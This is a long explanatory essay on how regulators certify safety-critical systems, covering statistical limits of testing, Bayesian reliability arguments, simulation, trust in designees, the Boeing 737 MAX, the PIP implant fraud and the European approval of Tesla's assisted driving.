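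The usual reference for cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a maker would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A large commercial fleet can eventually cover such distances, but the public is then taking part in the test.

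By the same arithmetic, testing can support less extreme claims. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and a maker could show that its vehicles match that rate with about 4 million miles without an injury. An emergency shutdown system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 successful demands, which a test rig might complete in a few weeks. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top level, SIL 4, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

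### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers remove faults as they find them, so they could try to extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But faults found later cause failures less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The calculation also assumes that no repair introduces a new fault.

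Developers of driverless cars have a similar curve for disengagements, in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues accept the curve for planning but argue against using it directly for safety decisions. A takeover is not a crash, and the count could fall simply because drivers trust the car more.

Testing faster than real time helps if the system normally receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs per second. But a flight control program already receives ten or more inputs per second in normal use, so its testing can't be sped up much.

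A third idea is to build two versions of a system and multiply their failure rates. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. This works fairly well for pumps that fail from wear. For software, Butler and Finelli found no good reason to assume independence, and no experiment could confirm it at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Two teams working separately may both write a detector that misses a pedestrian behind a wet windscreen, and multiplying then gives a failure rate that is far too low.

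### From a careful process to a safe product

Authorities nevertheless approve aircraft after perhaps a thousand test flights. They rely mainly on evidence about how the developers worked, which does not directly measure failures per hour. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that the two are connected because careful work makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and software without such faults will not fail dangerously however long it runs.

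Let p be the probability that the software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe in its intended use. Researchers call this the *probability of perfection*, or of fault-freeness. Let q be the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of completing n flights without a catastrophic software failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first doesn't. If p is 0.99, the chance of completing any number of flights without failure is at least 99 percent. That matters for aircraft types such as the Airbus A320, which had made over 62 million flights when Rushby and colleagues wrote.

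A high probability that software is fault-free is not enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider software that is 90 percent likely to be fault-free but, if faulty, would bring down one flight in a hundred. Few people would board an aircraft that relied on it. Evidence is also needed to show a limit on how often the software would fail if it is faulty, and a modest amount of past operation can provide that evidence.

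Suppose that the system has run for some period without failing, and that the authority wants to know its chance of surviving an equal period. Let u be the chance that a faulty system gets through one such period. The answer is the chance of surviving both periods divided by the chance of surviving the first:

(p + (1 − p)u²) ÷ (p + (1 − p)u)

Nobody knows u, so a cautious assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest chance of surviving next time. This value lies between the extremes, because a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already if u were close to 0, and is unlikely to fail next time if u is close to 1. The worst value is √p ÷ (1 + √p), which makes the chance of surviving 2√p ÷ (1 + √p).

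| Probability p of no dangerous fault | Guaranteed chance of surviving an equal period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% |

If p is zero, a clean record of any length guarantees nothing, because it may be the result of extraordinary luck. Littlewood and Strigini's observer reached an even chance only by spreading belief over the possible failure rates in a particular way. If p is 0.9, the same record guarantees a 97.4 percent chance.

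This could be the warrant that Holloway and Graydon couldn't find in DO-178C. The 71 objectives only have to make p fairly high, because operation then supplies the remaining evidence. They need not correspond to any failure rate. Rushby and colleagues call their account the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in some industries, particularly commercial aviation. It fits the practice, but other accounts might fit too. They proposed asking certifiers whether the account seemed plausible and whether realistic numbers would work, which is a sensible test because the account is meant to explain what certifiers do.

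The guarantee weakens if the future period is much longer than the past one. At p = 0.9, it falls to about 93 percent for a period ten times as long. A thousand test flights therefore can't support a prediction about the whole life of a fleet, but Rushby suggests that they only have to support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If nothing goes wrong in those months, they support a prediction for the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, develop this into a method for deciding how fast to expand while keeping the risk acceptable. Passengers in the first six months fly under a less certain prediction than later passengers do, probably without being told.

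Suppose that p is 0.9 and the invented shuttle fleet completes a year in which no fault kills anyone. Its chance of another such year is at least 97.4 percent, not far below the 98.5 percent that the European figure implies. But in the worst case, which gives the 97.4 percent, there is still a 5 percent chance that the shuttles have a fault that kills someone about every 17 months, nearly fifty times the European rate. An authority might reasonably accept this risk for one year with 50 shuttles and refuse it for a thousand towns.

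A single failure from a dangerous fault invalidates the argument, because p drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength. When a product reputed to have no design faults fails, its makers normally withdraw it until they find the cause, and nobody keeps citing the old argument.

### Where the probability could come from

The argument depends on p, and no standard gives a value for it. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating it from the developer's record or from how effective the checks are known to be. If the same organisation has built a series of similar products in the same way and all proved fault-free, the next one may be too. For the checks, suppose that programs of this size usually have two dangerous faults before verification, and that verification catches 95 percent of them. On average 0.1 faults remain, so the chance that none remains is about 90 percent if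 the faults are independent.

A developer's past successes are limited evidence that its next project will succeed. Under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes give 90 percent, but reaching 99 percent takes 98. Few organisations have built that many flight control systems, and even fewer have built them all the same way.

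Nobody can be sure that the earlier products were fault-free either, because they may have faults that twenty years of service never triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace the claim of "no faults" with a claim that the failure rate is so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. The earlier products' service can support that claim. Whether the new product belongs in the same category as the earlier ones remains a matter of judgement.

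Rushby and colleagues would also ask certifiers directly how many of 100 systems that met all seven objectives in one part of DO-178C would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The answers would be useful but not very reliable. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A certifier may see a few dozen systems in a career and learn of their faults decades later, if at all.

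Past errors in assessment are also a reason to keep p well below 1. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear power station as examples of assessments made before operation that turned out badly wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that the expensive analyses behind such approvals are "so often wrong", and that human wickedness is not the issue. An assessor who claims a p of 0.999 is claiming that only one in a thousand assessments like this one misses a dangerous fault, which the public record does little to support.

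A high p is easiest to defend for something small. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems with two channels, one complex and one so simple that it may be perfect. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 99 percent chance of being fault-free, the pair fails at most about once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the probabilities is easier to justify here than for two ordinary programs, because whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't depend on which demand the complex one failed on. This approach suits a shuttle with an emergency brake that stops for any solid object ahead. No one could claim that the pedestrian detector is perfect, because it certainly makes some mistakes.

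### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Bayesian inference* updates a probability as evidence comes in. It normally requires a complete *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Hardly anyone has such detailed beliefs, so analysts tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve. When the data contain few or no failures, that choice can largely determine the result.

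A prior that looks cautious can be dangerously optimistic. Suppose an assessor thinks a system has a 50 percent chance of being fault-free and, if it is faulty, considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The assessor then expects a faulty system to fail on half of all demands. A system that bad would fail almost immediately, so after 1,000 successes the assessor is 99.95 percent sure of another 1,000. The guaranteed figure in the table above is 82.8 percent. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that all failure probabilities are equally likely, for which the assessor had no evidence.

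With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor doesn't have to choose a curve. They state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. The calculation with p and u is a simple case. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to driverless cars. Some failures are likely in these cars, so the assessor doesn't have to believe that a car could be perfect. The assessor states an engineering goal, their confidence that the car already meets it, and a minimum failure rate for any car, which is above zero because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

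Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident, before any road test, that a car's fatality rate is a hundred times lower than the human one. The car then needs about 69 million miles without a death for 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on this work, contrasts that figure with RAND's 275 million. The reduction in miles depends on how many people die during the test as well as on the assessor's prior confidence. If 43 people die, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

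Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. That seems the most promising source. But a maker who has no good evidence before the road test still needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving, because the statistics can't make up for the missing evidence.

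The assumption that tests are independent also matters. Failures may come in clusters, for example whenever the sun is low. A long clean run is then weaker evidence, since the shuttle may not have met the conditions that cause failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In some cases, more failure-free testing eventually lowers the confidence that a cautious assessor can justify, because the longer the run, the more likely it seems that failures are clustered in conditions not yet met rather than rare and scattered. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this can't happen if the system may be perfect, as with a simple reactor protection system that the assessor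 is 70 percent sure has no faults, because a perfect system would explain any clean run.

### Proven in use

Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow *proven-in-use* arguments, which infer future reliability from past service. A component that has worked for years in other products may therefore need less new evidence. In a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but says it holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Every proven-in-use argument depends on the same condition.

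If the shuttle's maker already had identical fleets in 200 other towns, together running 30 million hours a year, a year without a death would satisfy the formula for 10⁻⁷. But if the maker updated the software every month, no version would run for more than 2.5 million hours, which would support only a claim twelve times weaker. To add the months together, the maker would have to argue that no update made the shuttle more dangerous, and the clean record of the earlier versions can't show that.

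In partial defence, Zhao and colleagues argue that the overall accident rate may change little as the learned software evolves, provided that a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents and stays the same. They call this a first approximation, because new software may make new kinds of mistakes that the safety subsystem doesn't catch.

A product's past record is weaker evidence if its surroundings change. Reliability data for the US infantry's rifles lost much of their value in Vietnam because of the humidity and changes in military discipline (Downer, 2017, *The Aviation Paradox*). Similarly, the shuttle routes in the 200 other towns may not pass a school. The record is also only useful if someone noticed and recorded the failures. A door controller that has run for 40 million hours in factories may have failed many times without anyone reporting it, if workers could just press the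 button again.

Assessors often either accept old evidence in full or discard it all. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for a middle course, using the example of an unchanged car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In the example, 14 percent of winter situations are adverse but only 9 percent of summer ones, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. By conservative Bayesian inference, 1,000 clean winter situations are then worth about 120 clean summer ones, so even a change that most people would expect to be harmless removes nearly nine-tenths of the evidence's value. The size of this loss depends on the example's assumptions. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the 10 percent doubt about the comparison.

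The quality of the records also matters. A log may record that a safety monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, but not whether it braked for nothing or failed to brake for a child. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even deliberately cautious use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A maker should therefore decide what to record before the fleet starts running, since nobody can recover the missing details later.

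Downer argues that civil aviation owes its success more to service experience and stable designs than to the tests and models in its official calculations. New airliners resemble old ones, and large numbers of nearly identical aircraft produce enough data to learn from. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for that. Driverless shuttles could be numerous enough, but frequent software changes would keep their designs from being stable.

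### What a simulator has to get right

Simulation allows far more testing than real roads do. By 2020 Waymo, the American driverless-car company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on real roads. Ten thousand copies of the shuttle's software, each driving through a simulated town at normal speed, would cover 30 million hours in about four months. If they killed nobody, the formula would give 95 percent confidence that the rate of fatal accidents in the simulated town is below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

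To carry that result over to the real town, the maker needs another claim. The real rate of fatal failures is at most the sum of two rates:

- the rate of fatal failures in situations that the simulator reproduces correctly and as often as they really occur;
- the rate at which the shuttle meets dangerous situations that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong.

Simulated hours reduce only the uncertainty about the risks that the simulator includes. Suppose it omits the spray from passing lorries, which blinds the sensors and causes one death per million hours. The real rate is then at least ten times the European figure of one death per ten million hours, however well the simulated shuttles did. To show by observation alone that all such omissions together cause deaths at less than the European rate, the maker would still need 30 million real hours.

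Downer calls the general difficulty the "problem of relevance". A test resembles the real world only in some ways, and no rigorous method can show that those include all the ways that matter. Downer acknowledges that engineers use imperfect models all the time, because most of their products don't have to be nearly perfect. But a very small difference between the model and the real world is enough to make a claim of 10⁻⁷ false.

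The problem is more manageable if the maker divides it up. Cameras could count how often a child steps out between parked vans near the school, and track tests could measure how the brakes behave on a wet road. The simulator would then only have to combine these measurements to calculate how often the shuttle would hit the child at different distances and speeds. Each part occurs often enough that the maker could check it against reality in weeks rather than centuries. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learned components, also treats demonstrating safety by mileage alone as infeasible and estimates failure probabilities separately for each situation.

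Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same idea to the inputs of a learned classifier. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and estimate how often each region occurs in use (the *operational profile*) and what share of its inputs the classifier gets wrong. They then multiply each region's frequency by its error rate and add up the results. For the shuttle's detector, a high error rate in dense fog would add little to the total if the shuttles stay in the depot then, while a low error rate at dusk could account for most of it. The method shows which estimates affect the total most, but it can't supply a frequency for a situation that nobody thought to include.

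Simulators also help to interpret real driving. When a shuttle brakes hard and no collision follows, the record doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers can replay the seconds before and calculate what would have happened without the braking, but the answer depends on the model, as Salako and Muhammad point out. For example, it may depend on whether the model assumes that a pedestrian would have stepped back.

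*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible where engineers can automate the tests or trust a realistic simulation. This might be possible for a robot in a closed warehouse, but it is much harder for a vehicle on public streets. For such a vehicle, simulated failures are more useful than simulated successes. If a simulated shuttle hits a child, engineers can repeat the situation on a track with a dummy to check whether the problem is real, even if the rest of the simulator is crude. A simulated year without failures is useful evidence only if the whole model is accurate. An authority could test the model's accuracy by having the maker predict, before each month of real driving, how often the shuttles will brake hard or pass too close to a cyclist, and then comparing the predictions with the logs.

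## Why certification depends on trust in people and organisations

If the shuttle's maker sends the authority its logs every month, the authority has to trust that the logs are complete, because it can't put an inspector on all 50 shuttles. The ninth item on the shuttle list, that the people who did the analyses and tests were competent and free to report bad results, therefore affects most of the others.

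To *trust* someone is to accept what they say without checking it. They are *trustworthy* if they know the subject, are honest, and can speak up without being punished. An authority may trust a laboratory that invents its results, or doubt one that reports them honestly. More trust is therefore not always better, and an authority needs a way to find out when it has trusted the wrong people.

### Why regulators assess people

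In *Watching the Watchmaker*, the sociologist John Downer (2009) argues that the FAA mostly assesses the people who build aircraft, because it cannot fully assess the aircraft. One of his examples is a test that looks simple, in which testers fire birds from a cannon into an engine running at high speed to see whether it survives. The birds must strike the engine's most vulnerable point, so engineers first have to agree where that is. The birds travel at 200 knots, but critics would prefer 250, the speed limit for aircraft below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that 200 is harsher, because the blade then takes a larger slice of the bird at the worst angle. A pilots' association doubts that anyone has proved this. Specialists in several fields settle such points by compromise and best guesses, and an aircraft has many other systems and tests.

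These judgements need *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by working closely with something and can't fully write down. Regulators have less of it than manufacturers do. Downer argues that even unlimited money would not close the gap, because inspectors would still not design engines themselves. In 1989 an internal FAA review found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. FAA staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or verify compliance.

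The FAA delegates this work to engineers whom the maker employs and pays. These *designees*, who usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, oversee tests and check designs. Congress first authorised the practice in the 1920s. In 1980 there were about three designees for each member of the FAA's certification staff. By 1992 there were eleven, and more than thirty in some sections that dealt with complex systems. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 1993 that designees were doing 90 to 95 percent of regulatory activities.

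The FAA can still judge the designees. It looks at their qualifications, experience and integrity, and at their standing among other engineers. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation and finds it in other industries too. An assessor for Britain's Ministry of Defence said that some companies had teams that were fine for safety-critical work and others that "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine".

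A designee who reports a serious fault may delay a project on which the employer has staked its future. Several official inquiries dismissed this conflict of interest, mainly because makers also lose money when their aircraft crash. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, few bought its successor, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete, because makers are also under commercial pressure, engineers are not the most impartial judges of systems they helped to build, and the FAA would be unnecessary if self-interest were enough.

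Downer's argument that regulators have to delegate is stronger than his argument that they can judge people well. If FAA staff can't tell a sound analysis from a weak one, they may also struggle to tell a sound engineer from a persuasive one. Other engineers can help, but those who know a designee best often work for the same company. Downer also cites a review of training records for 90 FAA certification engineers, in which 43 percent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken courses in management and human relations instead. Downer reads this as a sign of the agency's priorities, but an agency that neglected its engineers' technical skills would have similar records.

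### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners crash very rarely, even though their approval depends on contested tests and the judgement of interested parties. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer attributes this to stable designs, long service and the investigation of accidents. Regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed, judge that the design changes will do no harm, and expect the new type to be about as reliable as the old. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

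Accident investigators find problems that tests miss. Airliners have oval windows because two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, after cracks formed at the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem. Such lessons are often so specific that they help only if the next aircraft resembles the last one.

Concorde is Downer's example of what happens without this continuity. It had new wings, new alloys and an unusual cruising altitude, and only 14 aircraft entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it. One crash is weak evidence for such a precise comparison, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from one in 2 million flights to one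 in 9,000.

Service experience also limits how long misplaced trust can last, because a badly judged design eventually shows up in the accident record, but only after people have died.

### Other people an authority relies on

European product law relies heavily on notified bodies, the independent organisations that examine many medical devices and other products. The maker chooses the body and pays its fees, so a strict body may lose customers to a lenient one. Authorities trust the body to examine products thoroughly enough, and the body trusts the maker to show it the real product and files.

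The French company Poly Implant Prothèse abused its certifier's trust for years by filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had audited the company's quality system, but it announced its visits, and staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. The company's purchase records could have revealed the fraud, because it was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's Medical Device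 Regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

An authority that relies on a company's track record trusts that the company still has many of the people who did the earlier work. Downer quotes an interview with an oil industry regulator who asks contractors to consult the regulator before replacing key staff. For the shuttles, the authority could ask how many of the engineers who designed the braking system still work for the maker. If most have left, the maker's ten good years are weaker evidence about its next project.

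*Safety culture* is the set of habits that determines, among other things, whether people report problems and what happens to them when they do. An authority that relies on it assumes that if nobody reports a problem, there isn't one. The authority can test this assumption with confidential surveys, or by comparing the company's internal reports with repair records and complaints. If 50 shuttles run for a year and nobody reports a near miss, the authority should suspect that near misses are going unreported. European rules for driverless vehicles require some of this checking through an audit of the maker's safety management system.

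### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX looked like the kind of gradual change that Downer credits for aviation's safety, since it was a new version of an aircraft that had flown since 1967. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the tail surface to push the nose down. Before both crashes, a false sensor reading activated MCAS.

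Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated when it should not, the crew would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. Partly for this reason, Boeing rated such an activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, which allowed the design to rely on one sensor at a time. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The pilots in both crashes had to work out what was wrong while several warnings were active at once.

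The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". According to the committee, neither Boeing nor its designees who knew about the test told the FAA.

The assumption about what MCAS did also became outdated. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when it could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. Information about it had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with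 one another. The FAA could not independently judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know that Boeing had expanded the system.

Boeing had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor function. The House report quotes minutes from 2013 in which staff worried that calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. These costs were certain and immediate while a crash seemed unlikely, so the argument that makers and regulators share the same interest in safety fails here.

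There were warnings about the designees before the first crash. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had also given up part of the control that second-order regulation depends on. In the system Downer describes, the agency chose the designees, but under the arrangement Boeing used from 2009, the company selected them itself.

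Congress changed this with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual designees at makers of large aircraft, and it may fine a maker whose managers interfere with them. Makers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can control an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate safety findings on critical design features until it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA had already cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The aircraft's software now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once per event and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilot can counter by pulling back. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

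Congress kept delegation, which supports Downer's view that nobody has a workable alternative. The reforms have not settled whether Boeing deserves that trust. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. A month later an expert panel set up under the act reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture, and said that the company's structure still made retaliation against designees possible. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of that task in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks, which lets inspectors compare the two sets of results.

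### Borrowing another country's approval

A country that recognises a foreign approval does not have to repeat the tests, which a small authority may lack the staff and test track to do. But it must trust that the first authority was competent and independent, and that the results also hold on its own roads or in its own airspace. Before the 737 MAX crashes, other authorities accepted much of the FAA's work on Boeing aircraft this way. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and EASA carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

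Europe must now decide a similar question about Tesla's hands-off driver assistance. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and city streets, but the driver is responsible and must be ready to take over immediately. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on 10 April 2026 under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Because the system breaks some existing rules, Tesla used an EU procedure for new technology. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, the applicant must show that the system is at least as safe as the current rules require. The approval was provisional and valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise it while they waited for a vote on extending it to the whole EU.

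RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, and Tesla must report to the authority every month instead of once a year. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it said "at least as safe". Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". RDW said it could not always give details because makers share commercially sensitive information.

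RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". Even if any death would count as a relevant incident, the formula for failure-free tests rules out only death rates above one per 8 million kilometres, which is about 18 times the American average that RAND used.

Tesla has published some of its evidence in *Article 39*, which reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with the system on than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. The comparison accounts for the type of road but not for weather, traffic density or time of day, so drivers may have used the system when driving was easier. Tesla acknowledges this and says that the figures do not establish cause and effect. The figures also come mostly from North America, and RDW says that the American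 and European versions of the system are not directly comparable. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that independent researchers regard statistics that Tesla gave to Dutch and Swedish regulators as misleading marketing. RDW told Reuters that it had not relied on Tesla's statistics and had done its own extensive testing. RDW says it did use Tesla's European data, after checking how the company had collected them.

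The strongest public criticism came from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for evidence on how quickly hands-off drivers react, on night driving, and on whether people come to rely too much on the system over weeks or months. Two months later, ETSC (2026) asked who would investigate a crash in a country that had only recognised the Dutch approval, since Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB for road crashes. RDW answered a similar question by saying it would contact that country's authorities and discuss the situation, which leaves unclear who would discover that the original judgement had been wrong.

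ETSC also objected to how the EU would decide. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* calls the vote a major policy decision that a committee takes behind closed doors. Traficom's account of the law supports the claim that this is a major policy decision. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must then adapt the rules, and after about two years the technology would be open to every manufacturer. One authority's judgement about one company's product could therefore become the basis of a general rule.

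By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). The assessment behind the certificate had been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request.

Finland's Traficom examined the approval more closely. Its overall view was positive, and it said the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But its specialist Jukka Juhola called monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". Drivers may have to act before the system asks them to, and must first put their hands on a wheel that may already be turning. Boeing similarly relied on pilots to intervene. Traficom also looked at icy roads, overtaking on bends, and a setting that let the car exceed the detected speed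 limit by up to 50 percent.

Pressure from larger countries led to changes. *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* (Nedelea) reports that Germany's transport ministry backed EU-wide approval in October after agreeing with Tesla to cap the speed margin at 10 percent. RDW then approved the lower cap, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

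On 4 December the French transport minister said that France would vote to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level. The vote is due on 15 December 2026, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals already in force in the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries.

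Outsiders can't tell whether RDW deserves their trust, because the file that would help them judge is not public. RDW may have done excellent work. Its testing sounds substantial, and the public evidence does not show that the system is unsafe. But the countries that asked their own questions got a lower speed margin and stricter monitoring, which suggests that the first approval could have been better. Recognition is safer when the receiving country at least reads the file and checks the assumptions that depend on its own roads.

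### How much a written argument can replace trust

Supporters of explicit arguments, such as Rushby and Holloway, want the claims and assumptions behind an approval written down so that others can examine them. Downer doubts that documents can achieve this, and quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's view that an emphasis on rules and numbers only "displaces" the problem of trust. Readers of the shuttle's safety case, for example, must still trust whoever labelled the street scenes and whoever decided which test results to include. They may also lack the tacit knowledge to recognise a weak claim about the brakes.

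The implant fraud supports Downer's view. The company could have written a flawless argument about the approved gel while filling the implants with something else. Only someone who inspected the factory, the accounts or the implants could have discovered the fraud.

The MAX case better supports the other side. If Boeing had written down the claim that pilots correct an unwanted activation within four seconds, a reviewer who knew little about flight control software could still have asked for the evidence. Boeing would then have had to disclose the ten-second result, find better evidence or conceal the result from someone who had asked, which would have been riskier than saying nothing when nobody asks. An outside reviewer of an AI company can also ask for the evidence behind written claims, although the company may still control what the reviewer sees.

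Tacit knowledge also matters less for some assumptions than for others. Boeing's engineers knew more than anyone about the aircraft's tail, but airline pilots knew at least as much about what happens in a cockpit when several alarms sound. A Finnish driver may know better than a Dutch test engineer how long it takes to catch a skid on ice. Authorities could therefore publish the assumptions about human behaviour even when they keep the maker's software and designs confidential, as RDW could have done with Tesla.

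The authority needs ways to catch dishonesty and carelessness in the reporting of facts that readers cannot check. For the shuttles, it could choose the testing organisation itself and charge the maker for the tests, so that a tester would not lose the maker's business by being strict. It could also make unannounced visits to the depot, receive raw logs directly from the vehicles, and give the maker's engineers a confidential way to report problems. For an honest and careful shuttle company, these measures would mean some inconvenience and a small expense.

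## Which assumptions learning systems break

Inspections and confidential reporting can show an authority that a company's engineers are honest. But honest engineers can report only what they know, and nobody knows exactly why the invented shuttle's pedestrian detector takes one shape for a person and another for a lamp post. Conventional approval seldom had to allow for this, because programmers can usually explain their code. It relies on six premises, most of them unstated:

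1. Engineers can write down in full what the system must do.
2. A system that meets its requirements is safe.
3. Every line of code is there because of a requirement.
4. Tests that run all the code reveal a good deal about its behaviour.
5. Similar inputs give similar outputs.
6. A person is ready to take over.

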